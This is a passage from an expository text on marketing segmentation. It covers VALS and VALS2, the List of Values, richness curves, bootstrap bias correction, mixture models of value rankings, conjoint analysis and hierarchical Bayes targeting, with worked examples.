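| High | Thinkers | Achievers | Experiencers |
| Low | Believers | Strivers | Makers |
| Lowest | Survivors | Survivors | Survivors |

VALS2 changed the questions along with the theory. According to Novak and colleagues, it used 42 questions about motivation and how people see themselves, such as whether they like to try new things, and only four demographic items. A statement about oneself should become dated more slowly than one about Communist mayors. But liking new things is closer to a personality trait than to a value. VALS2 kept "Values" in its name but moved toward measuring personality, so any success it had in predicting purchases is weak evidence that values predict them.

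VALS2's segments were also much more equal in size. In the same survey, its eight segments ranged from 8.1% to 15.2% of the population, while the largest VALS group had 36.8%. A marketer learns little about people from knowing they belong to a very large segment. With the 1981 shares, two adults chosen at random had a 22% chance of being the same VALS type, mostly because so many people were Belongers. With VALS2 the chance was about 13%, close to the minimum of 12.5% for eight groups. The more even sizes make the system more informative on average, but a designer can produce nearly equal groups simply by choosing where to set the cutoffs.

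SRI dropped the "2" from "VALS 2" in 1991 because the original name was better known. VALS later passed to an employee-owned spin-off, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, which became Strategic Business Insights. According to SRI International's website, Strategic Business Insights now offers VALS in a form descended from the 1989 version.

*Bringing Futures into Focus* (2002), a sales brochure from the spin-off, SRIC-BI, credits VALS with helping a cruise line raise reservations by 400%, a Japanese carmaker raise American sales by 60% in six months, and an electric utility raise participation in an energy-saving program by 25%. The brochure gives no comparison with similar customers who received ordinary advertising, so readers can't tell how much of each increase was due to VALS. A new campaign, a price cut or a good year for cruises could have contributed. The cruise line and the utility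 also selected ZIP codes for their mailings, and ZIP codes differ in income and age as well as in personality. Vendors choose their best cases for brochures, and ten successes among twelve clients would be stronger evidence than ten among several hundred.

### How a richness curve works

The published comparisons had judged VALS and LOV mainly by variance explained (R²). Novak and colleagues, again including MacEvoy, argued that this was the wrong measure for a company choosing whom to target, because R² counts every difference between segments, including differences among people the company will never try to reach. They proposed the richness curve instead. Richness is the share of people in a target group who use the product.

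To draw the curve, an analyst ranks the segments by their share of users. The first point is the richness of the best segment alone. The analyst then adds the second-best segment and calculates the share of users in the two together, and continues until the target is the entire market. For a target made up of several segments,

richness = (size₁ × user share₁ + size₂ × user share₂ + …) / total size of the target.

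At the far right of the curve, the target includes everyone, so its richness equals the base rate. The vertical distance between the curve and the base rate shows what the company gains by targeting instead of advertising to people at random.

The same article's three invented schemes all have a base rate of 42% and an R² of 0.08, and they show how much richness can differ from variance explained. For each scheme, the table gives the share of users in each of its eight 50-person segments.

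| Scheme | Best segment | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Worst segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 54% | 40% | 38% | 36% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| B | 63% | 57% | 51% | 45% | 39% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| C | 54% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 30% | 10% |

Averaging each row from the left gives the richness at different target sizes:

| Part of the market targeted | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
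|---|---|---|---|
| Best eighth | 74% | 63% | 54% |
| Best quarter | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Best half | 52% | 54% | 51% |
| Best three quarters | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Everyone | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Schemes A, B and C have the same R², but each suits a different strategy. Scheme A is best for a maker of an expensive specialty product that can afford to reach only an eighth of the market. Scheme B is slightly better for a company that wants to reach half the market. Scheme C is the worst for finding enthusiasts, but the best for a company that wants to reach all but the least promising quarter of the market.

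A target can also be rich in users and still miss most of them. In scheme A, 74% of the people in the best eighth are users, but they make up only about 22% of all users in the market. Researchers who care about coverage use the Lorenz curve, which shows the proportion of all users that a target contains. The Gini coefficient, which summarizes the curve, is highest for scheme B (0.32) and nearly the same for A and C (0.28). The average gain in richness over all target sizes is highest for A (12.7 percentage points), followed by B (11.7) and C (8.6). Novak and colleagues thought the richness measure fitted the marketer's problem better, but doubted that any single figure should decide the matter. An average over all target sizes includes targets of 80% or more of the market, which few managers would consider.

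### Wine with dinner

Novak and colleagues then compared the real systems VALS, VALS2, LOV and DuoVALS2. DuoVALS2 is a finer version of VALS2 that combines each person's main segment with a secondary one to make 34 groups. Using a 1987 Chilton Research national survey of 2,591 adults, they tested how well each system could find people who drank wine with dinner at least twice a month. The base rate was 14.3%.

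| System | Segments | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| VALS2 | 8 | 0.085 |
| DuoVALS2 | 34 | 0.076 |
| VALS | 8 | 0.060 |
| LOV | 7 | 0.013 |

Adjusted R² penalizes a scheme for having more segments, because extra segments fit chance differences more closely. LOV's value is only 0.013, but with a base rate of 14.3%, this means that the share of wine drinkers in a LOV segment typically lay about four percentage points above or below the average. The typical gap was nearly nine points for VALS and ten for VALS2.

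The richness curves ranked the systems differently. For targets of up to about 15% of the population, VALS2 gained almost twice as much over the base rate as either VALS or LOV did. If one of the older systems raised the share of wine drinkers by ten points, VALS2 would raise it by nearly twenty. LOV was therefore competitive with VALS for small targets, even though its R² was less than a quarter as large. VALS2 kept its advantage until the target reached about 30% of the population, after which the four systems were almost indistinguishable.

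This is reasonable evidence that VALS2 improved on VALS for a wine seller targeting a small share of the market, but it has limits. Drinking wine with dinner is a single behavior, and it probably varies with income and education. None of the four curves used demographics alone, so part of VALS2's advantage could come from its four demographic questions. The estimates were also imprecise. For a target of 10% of the market, the VALS2 curve had a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a 95% range would extend roughly ten points in either direction.

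SRI supplied the data, employed one of the researchers and sold the winning system. The survey took place in 1987, midway through SRI's development of VALS2. This does not make the result wrong, and nobody could have published the comparison without SRI's cooperation, but a survey by an independent team after the system was complete would have been a stricter test.

The curve also assumes that the company can deliver its message to exactly the people it has chosen. A company can't buy a list of Innovators from a magazine publisher, so it has to write an advertisement that appeals to them and hope they notice it. Novak and colleagues therefore describe the curve as an upper limit. Even at its highest, the VALS2 curve stayed below 50%, so the best guess about any one member of the target was still that the person did not regularly drink wine with dinner.

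### Why the best-looking segment disappoints

A richness curve also exaggerates the richness of its top segment, because the segment that ranks first in a survey probably does so partly by chance. In DuoVALS2, for example, the smallest segment contained 0.12% of the sample, or about three people. If two of them happened to drink wine, the segment would have a richness of 67% and go to the front of the curve.

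Novak and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method of estimating error by resampling, to correct for this. The computer starts by treating the survey's results as if they described an entire population, so that the true richness is known. It draws a random sample of the original size from this imaginary population, ranks the segments in it and records how rich the best target appears to be. It does this 200 times and averages the results. The average will usually exceed the known value, and the excess is an estimate of how much luck adds when someone picks the best segments. The analyst subtracts it from the original figure:

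corrected richness = observed richness − (average in resamples − observed richness)

For example, if the best segment in the survey has 60% users and the best segments in the resamples average 63%, the estimated excess is three points and the corrected richness is 57%.

The correction nearly eliminated scheme C's advantage. Its best segment has 54% users against a base rate of 42%, an apparent gain of twelve points. After the correction, its curve was almost flat, and the 95% range included the base rate at nearly every target size. With 50 people in each segment, the differences among C's top six segments could easily be due to chance. Scheme A's curve hardly changed, because its best segment was so far ahead that chance would seldom alter the ranking.

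In simulations by Novak and colleagues, surveys with small samples overstated the richness of the best 10% of the market much more than surveys with large ones. Averaged over a range of conditions, the overstatement with 250 respondents was 5.7 percentage points before the correction and 2.4 after it. With 1,000 respondents, it was 1.5 points before and 0.3 after. In one condition, with twelve segments and 250 respondents, it reached almost eleven points.

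The bootstrap leaves some of the bias because it starts from survey results in which chance has already exaggerated the differences between segments. The segments are therefore easier to tell apart in the imaginary population than in reality, chance changes their order less often, and the bootstrap underestimates the bias. A company with enough respondents can avoid this bias with a holdout sample, choosing its target in one half of the survey and measuring the target's richness in the other. Each step then uses only half the respondents, which may be too few for a company that surveyed 250 people.

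### Testing a system whose scoring is secret

Outsiders could reanalyze LOV because its items and usual scoring were public. Kamakura and Novak applied a different method of grouping people to the same LOV answers and raised the average variance explained from 1.2% to 2.2%. VALS was closed, so only SRI could remove its demographic questions and test how well the attitudes predicted on their own, which was the most important question about the product.

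A company can still test whether a secret system is useful. It asks the vendor to classify a sample of the company's customers before anyone knows what they will buy. It then builds a simple model for the same customers from age, income, education and any purchase records it has. A few months later, it compares both sets of predictions with actual sales. If adding the vendor's segments does not improve the simple model's predictions, the company has no reason to pay for them, however persuasive the portraits are. The company should also decide beforehand which measure it will use and how large a target it can afford, because one system could score better on R² and another on richness.

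This test would not reveal what the segments measure. VALS2 might improve a forecast because it captures motivation, or because it combines age and income in a way that the simple model missed. A wine seller can ignore this difference, but it matters to respondents because it determines whether the label describes them at all. A person labeled a Believer could not find out whether the label came from their answers about themselves or from their age and income.

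## Segments defined by a whole value system

Kamakura and Novak improved the predictions of the List of Values (LOV) by using answers that earlier researchers had collected but ignored. Sorting people by their top value puts each person in one of nine groups, whereas a complete ranking of the nine values has 362,880 possible orders.

A segment defined by a top value alone can group people who have little else in common. Of two people who both put security first, one may rank warm relationships second and accomplishment last, while the other may do the reverse. If Rokeach was right that people settle conflicts between values by priority, these two will act alike when their security is at stake and differently in many other situations. Offered an equally secure but more impressive job in a distant city, the first would probably stay near friends and the second would probably take the job.

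However, the lower ranks are less reliable. In Hollen's retests, students' middle choices moved much more than their top ones. An analyst who uses the whole ranking therefore gets more information but also more error, and needs a method that allows for that error.

### Rankings as noisy evidence

In *Value Segmentation* (1991), Kamakura and Mazzon developed a method for grouping people by their whole value system, using rankings from Rokeach's survey. Kamakura and Novak applied it to the List of Values (LOV) a year later. The method assumes that the population contains several segments, each with its own value system that can't be observed directly. Members of a segment share the same system, but their answers vary around it.

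The idea extends psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, which holds that the worth a person attaches to an item varies a little from moment to moment. The person therefore usually, but not always, prefers the item with the higher average worth. The closer two values are in importance to someone, the more often their order will switch.

For each segment *s*, the model estimates a utility *u* for each value *j*, a number that represents how much the value is worth to the segment. A formula turns the utilities into importance weights that add up to 1:

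w(j, s) = exp(u(j, s)) / Σ exp(u(k, s)), with the sum taken over all the values *k*.

For example, if security, accomplishment and fun had utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three utilities would leave the weights unchanged. Like the rankings behind them, the weights therefore show only a segment's priorities, not how much it cares about its values overall.

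The model also estimates the size of each segment, as a share of the population. The probability of seeing a particular ranking is then

P(ranking) = Σ size(s) × P(ranking | segment s), with the sum taken over all the segments.

A computer searches for the group sizes and utilities that make the survey's rankings most probable. Statisticians call this a mixture model because it treats the population as a mixture of hidden groups.

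The last step is to work out where each person probably belongs. Bayes' rule combines how common a segment is with how likely its members are to give that person's answers:

P(segment s | ranking) = size(s) × P(ranking | segment s) / P(ranking).

An invented example with two segments shows how this works. The first contains 60% of the population, and its members rank security first with probability 0.5. The second contains the other 40%, and its members do so with probability 0.1. If a person ranks security first, the probability that they belong to the first segment is

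(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88.

The person's second choice can overturn this. Suppose that, among people who put security first, 5% of the first segment and 40% of the second put excitement next. If someone gives both answers, the probability that they belong to the first segment falls to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.016), or 0.48. A top-value rule would still class this person as security-minded, although the two segments are now about equally likely.

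K-means clustering places everyone in exactly one segment, which hides any doubt about where a person belongs. A mixture model estimates the probability that a person belongs to each segment, but it makes no allowance for someone whose value system matches none of them. It also treats every departure from a segment's shared priorities as error, so it cannot distinguish a person in a security-minded segment who really values excitement from one who misread the question. Individual-level models, which marketers later applied to purchases, relax the assumption that everyone in a segment has the same priorities. AI researchers have kept the mixture structure for some of the reward models they use in training.

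### Four American value systems

Kamakura and Novak combined each person's two top choices and nine ratings into one ranking, which had ties if the person gave several values the same rating. They kept only people with fewer than four ties, which reduced the sample from 1,406 to 1,331.

The 75 people they dropped may have differed from the rest in an important way. Van Herk, Schoonees and colleagues (2015) observe in *Competing for the Same Value Segments* that some people draw firm distinctions between values, while others consider most of them about equally important. A method that depends on rankings is poorly suited to the second group. Its advantage is that a generous rater and a harsh rater can end up with the same ranking. Van Herk and colleagues used ratings, so they had to build a correction for such response styles into their model.

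To decide how many segments to use, Kamakura and Novak fitted the model with one to six and compared the results on the consistent Akaike information criterion (CAIC):

CAIC = −2 ln L + k(ln N + 1).

Here L is the probability of the observed rankings under the model, k is the number of quantities it estimates, and N is the sample size. A lower score is better. Adding a segment improves the fit, but the second term increases with the extra quantities that the segment requires. The score fell from 30,808.9 with one segment to 30,549.4 with four, then rose to 30,580.5 with five. This is good evidence that Americans did not all share a single value system, but weaker evidence that there were four separate types, because priorities may still vary smoothly from person to person.

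The table shows the values on which each segment stood out. A positive score means the value mattered more to that segment than to the others.

| Segment | Size | Unusually important | Unusually unimportant | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.3% | Security (1.43) | Warm relationships (−0.95), accomplishment (−0.40) | Security |
| B | 31.8% | Warm relationships (0.74), belonging (0.70) | Excitement (−1.30), fun and enjoyment (−0.90) | Maturity |
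| C | 30.3% | Accomplishment (1.06), self-fulfillment (0.57) | Security (−0.88), warm relationships (−0.71) | Achievement |
| D | 16.6% | Fun and enjoyment (0.95), warm relationships (0.92), excitement (0.77) | Security (−0.74), accomplishment (−0.60) | Enjoyment |

The model produced the sizes and scores, but Kamakura and Novak chose the labels in the last column. They based the labels on an early version of Schwartz's theory, which places security opposite achievement, and enjoyment opposite maturity, a group of values that includes wisdom, tolerance and deep emotional relationships. The segments fit these oppositions well. This supports the theory, because a ranking forces some values down when others go up but does not determine which ones.

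A person's top value only partly predicts their segment. Guessing the most common segment among people with the same top value would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing segment B for everyone. Accomplishment was a good predictor, since 68% of those who ranked it first were in segment C. Self-respect, the most popular top value, was a poor one, because the people who chose it were divided among the four segments in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

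### "Warm relationships with others"

Kamakura and Novak suspected that people read the phrase "warm relationships with others" in two ways. Of the 218 people who ranked it first, 52.3% fell in segment B and 38.1% in segment D, although these segments disagreed sharply about fun and excitement. Kamakura and Novak took this as support for their suspicion. They attributed B's answers to empathy and D's to hedonism, including an interest in sexual relationships. An earlier study had suggested the same, because ratings of warm relationships went together with ratings of fun and excitement.

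If they were right, the segment produced by the top-value method was based on a misunderstanding. Members of B were more likely than others to attend religious events and do things around the home. Members of D preferred sports, outdoor activities and situation comedies, so an advertisement about companionship that suited one group could easily bore the other.

But the model estimates how people rank a phrase, and doesn't show what they mean by it. Members of segment D may have wanted the same lasting friendships as members of B, and excitement as well. Kamakura and Novak's own summary of the results leaves room for this. It maps the segments on three dimensions: hedonism, achievement, and empathy or concern about others. Segments B and D were far apart on hedonism but almost equal on empathy, at 0.50 and 0.49. If D's members cared about others as much as B's did, it is hard to argue that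 their interest in warm relationships was really hedonism. Asking a few dozen people from each segment to describe a warm relationship would have helped settle the question.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) investigated what people have in mind when they think of a value. In a study of 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, the researchers found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviors students gave as examples of the same values. Defining each value in the questionnaire would not remove this kind of difference, because two people can accept the same definition of helpfulness and still think of different ways to be helpful.

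Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that a value can lead people to take an action only if they believe the action expresses that value. Someone who cares about nature but thinks recycled bottles end up in a landfill has no reason to recycle. Even if a questionnaire measured this person's values perfectly, a prediction about their recycling based on those values would fail. Thompson and Troester (2002), in *Consumer Value Systems in the Age of Postmodern Fragmentation*, make a related criticism of the whole Rokeach tradition. They argue from their research on natural-health consumers that it pays too little attention to what values mean to the people who hold them.

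### Other models and later years

The segments also depend on the statistical model. *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016) compares several ways of grouping people by how they ranked four political goals, two materialist and two postmaterialist. A predefined rule from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart classed 52.5% of people as materialist, fewer than 8% as postmaterialist and the rest as mixed. Two mixture models without a mixed group put the share of postmaterialists at 22.5% and 20.8%.

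The mixture models produced similar estimates of that figure, and both divided the materialists by which materialist goal came first. But a different group was larger in each model. The two groups made up 44.9% and 32.6% of the sample in one model, and the corresponding groups made up 35.2% and 44.1% in the other. A company that targeted the largest segment would have targeted different people depending on which model its analyst preferred.

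Another difficulty is that the usual methods implicitly assume that segments do not change, as Wedel and Kamakura (2000) point out in *Dynamic Segmentation*. Brangule-Vlagsma, Pieters and Wedel (2002), in *The dynamics of value segments*, tested this assumption by extending Kamakura and Mazzon's model to a nationwide Dutch sample that answered Rokeach's questions about terminal values over three years. Each segment's value system remained stable, but many people switched segments. A marketer could therefore have used the same segment descriptions for all three years, but would have had to update the list of who belonged to each.

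Some of the switching probably reflected real changes in people's values. VU Amsterdam's *What we find important changes over time* (2025) describes a study in which Ingmar Leijen followed 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years and found that Millennials revised their values faster than older generations, although some core values were surprisingly stable. Measurement error probably caused some of the switching too. If a person's probabilities of belonging to two segments are 0.52 and 0.48, one changed answer can move them into the other segment even if their values haven't changed.

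### How much the whole ranking improved prediction

Segments based on value systems predicted better than top-value segments on 115 of the 138 questions, which covered activities, donations, magazines and television. Average adjusted R² was 2.21% for the value-system segments and 1.20% for the top-value segments.

The comparison was reasonably fair. The model formed the segments using only answers about values, not behaviors, and its four segments outperformed a scheme with at least twice as many. The result is good evidence that the lower ranks contain useful information. It does not amount to 115 separate confirmations, because the same people answered every question and many of the activities go together, such as attending church and reading the Bible. Kamakura and Novak expected complete rankings, without ties, to do better still.

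R² nearly doubles, but the practical improvement is smaller. For an activity that half the population takes part in, an R² of 1.20% means that the share of participants in a segment typically differs from 50% by about five and a half points. With an R² of 2.21%, the typical difference is about seven and a half points.

Some results were stronger than the average. The segments accounted for 10.4% of the variance in drinking imported beer, 7.8% in drinking domestic beer and 7.3% in reading the Bible, but none of the 138 figures was as high as the 12% for age. Segment B had more women and older people, segment C was better educated, and segment D was younger and had lower incomes. The regressions did not control for these differences.

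Kamakura and Novak also interpreted their evidence loosely when they compared the segments' behavior with their values. They expected the security-minded members of segment A to avoid new things, and they supported this by noting that the group was less likely to eat brown rice and whole-wheat bread or to drink wine and imported beer. That may reflect caution, but it may also reflect the group's lower level of education or what the local store sold.

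### Are values remote causes of behavior?

Kamakura and Novak argued that one should expect low figures. They saw values as among the most central and stable influences on a person's behavior, but also among the most remote from any particular decision, which prices, promotions and advertisements affect more directly. They therefore thought it unlikely that a company could segment the market for any one product by values alone.

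Arithmetic supports this defense up to a point. Suppose a value affects a purchase only through an attitude to the product, and the correlations between value and attitude and between attitude and purchase are both 0.4. The value will then correlate with the purchase at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which accounts for 2.6% of the variance. Two moderately strong links can therefore produce a result about as weak as Kamakura and Novak's. But the result would also be weak if values had no effect and merely varied with age, so the defense needs other evidence.

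If values are remote causes, attitudes to a product should predict purchases better than values do. WARC, a marketing information service, reports a test by Stefan Scheuffelen, Jan Kemper and Malte Brettel, who surveyed 3,219 customers of a European online clothing retailer and combined the answers with records of 163,000 clicks. Segments based on attitudes to fashion or to online shopping differed more in their clicks and orders than segments based on values did. Clicks on search-engine advertising were 36.4% above average in one fashion-attitude segment, but chance probably inflates this figure because that segment was the most responsive. One strength of the study is that it used recorded behavior. Kamakura and Novak would have predicted its result, but the result would look much the same if values had no influence on shopping.

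Corfman, Lehmann and Narayanan (1991) tested the links in the chain more directly in *Values, Utility, and Ownership*. Their model connected consumers' values, the utility of durable goods and ownership of those goods, and data from 735 adults supported its structure. Adding a measure of materialism to LOV also improved prediction, so some of LOV's weakness came from what the list left out rather than from the remoteness of values.

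If values are a stable cause of behavior, they should also predict it some time ahead. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) studied between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults. The values people considered highly important correlated with their behavior one and two years later, including donations to charity, significantly more strongly than less important values did. Because the values were measured first, it is less likely that people had simply adjusted their stated values to match what they had just done, but a common cause such as religious upbringing could still explain the correlation.

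An earlier study, *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022), found the same pattern for current behavior, including spending on clothes and shoes. The more important a value was to people, the more closely it tracked their reported behavior. A population average therefore understates how well a value predicts the behavior of people who care a lot about it. This supports the top-value method, which at least picks out a value that matters to the person relative to their other values.

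Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviors that express them, but security, conformity, achievement and benevolence did so only marginally. These values are all equally abstract, so remoteness from behavior alone does not explain the difference. Social pressure may explain part of it, since most people lock their doors and help their relatives whatever their priorities. The values that defined Kamakura and Novak's segments A and C are therefore among those least likely to show in behavior.

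Most of this evidence also relies on people's reports of their own behavior. A respondent in Kamakura and Novak's study who likes to think of themselves as cultured may overstate both how much they value self-fulfillment and how often they attend lectures. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* describes the link between values and actual, rather than reported, behavior as weak or even nonexistent. A partial remedy is to ask someone else as well. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) had 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States rate a partner's behavior as well as their own. A partner can also be mistaken, but is less likely to distort the answers to fit the other person's self-image.

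The idea that values act indirectly is therefore plausible, and it explains why a real influence could produce such low correlations, but it does not make the predictions more useful. If values influence purchases only through attitudes, a company that has measured its customers' attitudes to a product learns nothing more about their purchases by measuring their values. A value score could still be useful when nobody has an attitude yet, as with a product that doesn't exist, because the same priorities should apply to new choices. Kamakura and Novak asked only about familiar activities in their 138 questions, so they did not test this advantage.

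## Purchase histories, choice experiments and engagement data

Marketers who distrusted value scores could forecast demand for a product that didn't exist yet by showing people several possible versions and recording which ones they chose. For products already on sale, they used purchase records. Both methods predict choices from other choices, so neither requires a theory of what the buyer values.

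### Why Yankelovich and Meer turned against psychographics

Yankelovich helped start the search for psychological segments in 1964, but by 2006 he and Meer thought it had gone wrong. They accepted that psychographics helped advertisers create appealing characters, but called it very weak at predicting what people would buy in a particular product category. A Miller Lite campaign featuring mud-wrestling supermodels made an impression on young men, but sales did not rise. Sales rose after another campaign told drinkers that the beer had fewer carbohydrates than Bud Light.

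Their main example is a manufacturer of home heating and cooling systems they call HomeAirCo. A research company divided the market into five types, and an advertising agency turned them into characters, including a traditionalist who botches a repair while his wife nags him to call HomeAirCo. The campaign was entertaining, but every segment contained the same number of HomeAirCo customers, so the company couldn't tell which people were most likely to upgrade. The study also missed people who had bought older homes in wealthy neighborhoods, who in the company's experience were probably the best prospects. Equal numbers of existing customers don't prove that the five types were equally willing to upgrade, but the segmentation didn't help the company find out.

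Yankelovich and Meer also cite a 2004 survey of 200 senior executives at large companies. In the previous two years, 59% had conducted a major segmentation exercise, but only 14% said they got real value from it. If the 14% refers to all 200 executives, about a quarter of those who had done the exercise reported real value. The survey covered segmentation in general, so it is weak evidence against psychographics in particular.

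Both men had a commercial interest in the argument. Meer was a partner at Marakon Associates, the consulting firm that ran the survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit, and Yankelovich chaired a market research firm. Their examples are client stories like those VALS vendors told.

One of these stories does show how purchase records can answer a question that a values questionnaire could not. A razor company feared that a better disposable razor would take sales from its own razors with replaceable blades. Household purchase records showed that very few men switched between the two kinds, so the company launched the disposable, which won a lasting market share without hurting the company's other brands.

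### Conjoint analysis

Purchase records can't cover features that nobody has sold. For these, Yankelovich and Meer recommend conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature adds to a person's liking for a product. Researchers show people different versions of the product, ask them to rate the versions or choose between them, and use the answers to calculate each feature's value, called its part-worth.

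In one of Yankelovich and Meer's examples, a pet food company let consumers add features to a bag on a computer screen, then asked how much more they would pay for various combinations. Suppose that one shopper rates four such bags out of ten:

| Bag | Resealable | Handle | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | $20 | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | $24 | 6 |
| 3 | No | Yes | $24 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | $20 | 10 |

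The part-worth of the seal is the average rating of the bags that have it minus the average rating of those that don't:

(6 + 10)/2 − (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

The same calculation gives 1 for the handle and −3 for the extra $4. Each extra dollar lowers the rating by 0.75 points, so the shopper should be willing to pay about $5.33 for the seal and $1.33 for the handle. The analyst can also predict the rating of a bag the shopper never saw. One with a seal, a handle and a price of $24 should score 5 + 4 + 1 − 3 = 7. This assumes that the features' effects add up, so that a seal is worth the same with or without a handle.

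Like Rokeach's ranking, conjoint analysis makes people choose between things they want. But it measures trade-offs between features of one product, which are much closer to a purchase decision than trade-offs between honesty and ambition. The answers are still hypothetical, since shoppers don't spend any money.

The example has four ratings and four unknowns (three part-worths and the rating of the plain bag), so there is no way to detect a careless answer. If the shopper had given the last bag 8 instead of 10, the handle's part-worth would have fallen to zero. Real studies have the same problem on a larger scale. Andrews, Ansari and Currim, in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, simulated products with six attributes at three levels each, which makes 729 possible products and 13 quantities to estimate per person. Each simulated consumer rated only 18 or 27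 products. When they fitted a separate model to each consumer, the models overfitted, treating random variation in the ratings as preference.

### Hierarchical Bayes and shrinkage

Hierarchical Bayes estimation reduces overfitting by using everyone's answers to interpret each person's. At the lower level of the model, each person's answers reflect their own preferences with some error. At the upper level, those preferences vary around a population average. The method estimates both levels together. In *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, Rossi and Allenby attribute the growth of such methods in marketing to better computation and more detailed marketplace data.

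In the simplest case, the estimate for one person is a weighted average:

estimate = w × person's own average + (1 − w) × population average,

w = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance / n).

The between-person variance measures how much people's true preferences differ. The within-person variance measures how much one person's answers scatter around their own true preference, and n is the number of answers. If the between-person variance is 1, the within-person variance is 4 and there are four observations, then

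w = 1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5.

The person's own data therefore get half the weight. If a shopper's answers suggest that a seal is worth 4 points and the population average is 2, the estimate is 3. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. It weakens as the record grows:

| Observations | Weight on the person's own data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

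Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average. With four observations, the shopper's own average has an expected squared error of 4/4 = 1. Using the population average instead also gives an expected squared error of 1. An equal mixture of the two has an expected squared error of 0.5. The weight w is also the reliability of the shopper's average. Single answers with these variances correlate at 0.2, and the formula for combining questionnaire items gives a four-item scale a reliability of 0.5, which equals w.

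The estimates are least accurate for people with unusual tastes. After four observations, someone whose true preference is two points above the average will typically get an estimate only one point above it. That error falls to 0.4 points after 16 observations and keeps shrinking with more, whereas a segment average doesn't adjust as data about the individual accumulates.

The analyst can also let the population average depend on demographic variables such as age and income. The estimate for a new customer then starts at the average for similar people, and the customer's own choices gradually outweigh that average.

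### What purchase history adds to demographics

Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, used a hierarchical model to calculate how much money a company would gain by customizing its coupons with different kinds of information about households. A coupon loses money if it goes to someone who would have paid full price, so a company that can identify these people will do better than one that sends everybody the same coupon.

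Rossi and colleagues estimated that targeting coupons using even a fairly short purchase history would produce 2.5 times the net revenue gain of a blanket coupon. Knowing about a single purchase raised the gain by 50%. Demographic information was of limited value by comparison. However, they used the same model to choose the coupons and to estimate the revenue, so any error in the model could have affected both.

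*Optimal Price Targeting* (2021) avoided this problem in a study of mayonnaise purchases. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal fitted models to 15 months of household data and used each model to decide which households should get a discount from $4.79 to $3.00. They then looked at shopping trips in the next seven months on which a household happened to face the price the model had recommended for it. They weighted these trips to account for how often each price occurred, which let them estimate profits without relying on the model's own predictions.

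| Policy or model | Information about the customer | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| No coupon | None | $5.50 |
| Blanket coupon | None | $6.45 |
| Neural network | Basic demographics | $5.87 |
| Neural network | More demographics | $6.35 |
| Neural network | More demographics and purchase history | $7.41 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Basic demographics and purchase history | $7.53 |

With only demographics, even an extended set, the neural network did worse than a blanket coupon. With purchase histories, both models clearly did better. The hierarchical model earned 16.7% more than the blanket coupon, and its gain over no coupon ($2.03) was about 2.1 times the blanket coupon's gain ($0.95). That ratio is close to Rossi and colleagues' 2.5, although they measured revenue and used different data. The standard errors were mostly around $0.40, so the small difference between the two best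 models could easily be due to chance.

Smith and colleagues also found that, across the models, profits had almost no correlation (−0.08) with predictive accuracy, measured as the average probability a model gave to what customers actually did. Households bought no mayonnaise on 96% of their trips, so a model could score well mainly by predicting that they wouldn't buy any. As with the richness curves for VALS and the List of Values, a general measure of accuracy was a poor guide to which system was best for a particular decision.

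These results concern established customers, because the study included only households with data for every month. The study also compared purchase history with demographics rather than with values, so it doesn't show how much a values questionnaire would add to purchase history.

### Do segments understate differences between people?

Hierarchical models usually assume that preferences vary smoothly across the population, whereas mixture models assume that people fall into a few groups. Allenby and Rossi write in *Hierarchical Bayes* that dozens of studies have found that a continuous distribution represents people's differences better. They add that segmentation researchers often wrongly claim to have found a small number of homogeneous groups.

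In 1999 Allenby and Rossi had raised a more specific objection, which Andrews and colleagues summarize. A mixture model can estimate an individual's preferences by averaging those of the segments, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each. This average cannot fall outside the range of the segments. If one segment values a seal at 1 point and another at 3, the estimate for a shopper who values it at 5 will be at most 3. The method therefore understates how much people differ, and is most wrong about those with the strongest preferences.

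Andrews and colleagues compared mixture models with hierarchical models, using simulated consumers whose true preferences they knew. They were surprised to find that the mixture models estimated individual preferences and predicted ratings as well as the hierarchical ones. This is evidence that a model with segments can work well for individuals. But in most of the simulations, the consumers belonged to two or three fairly tight groups, which suited the mixture models, so the evidence is weaker for populations in which preferences vary widely and smoothly.

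The same simulations also showed that statistical procedures can easily find segments that don't exist. In 16 of the data sets, all the consumers came from a single group with continuous variation. The usual criteria for choosing the number of segments, including the one Kamakura and Novak used, selected two or more segments in 12 of those 16. They used rankings rather than ratings, so the error rate may not apply directly to their study, but the result adds to the doubt about whether their four segments were separate types.

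### When choices don't show what people want

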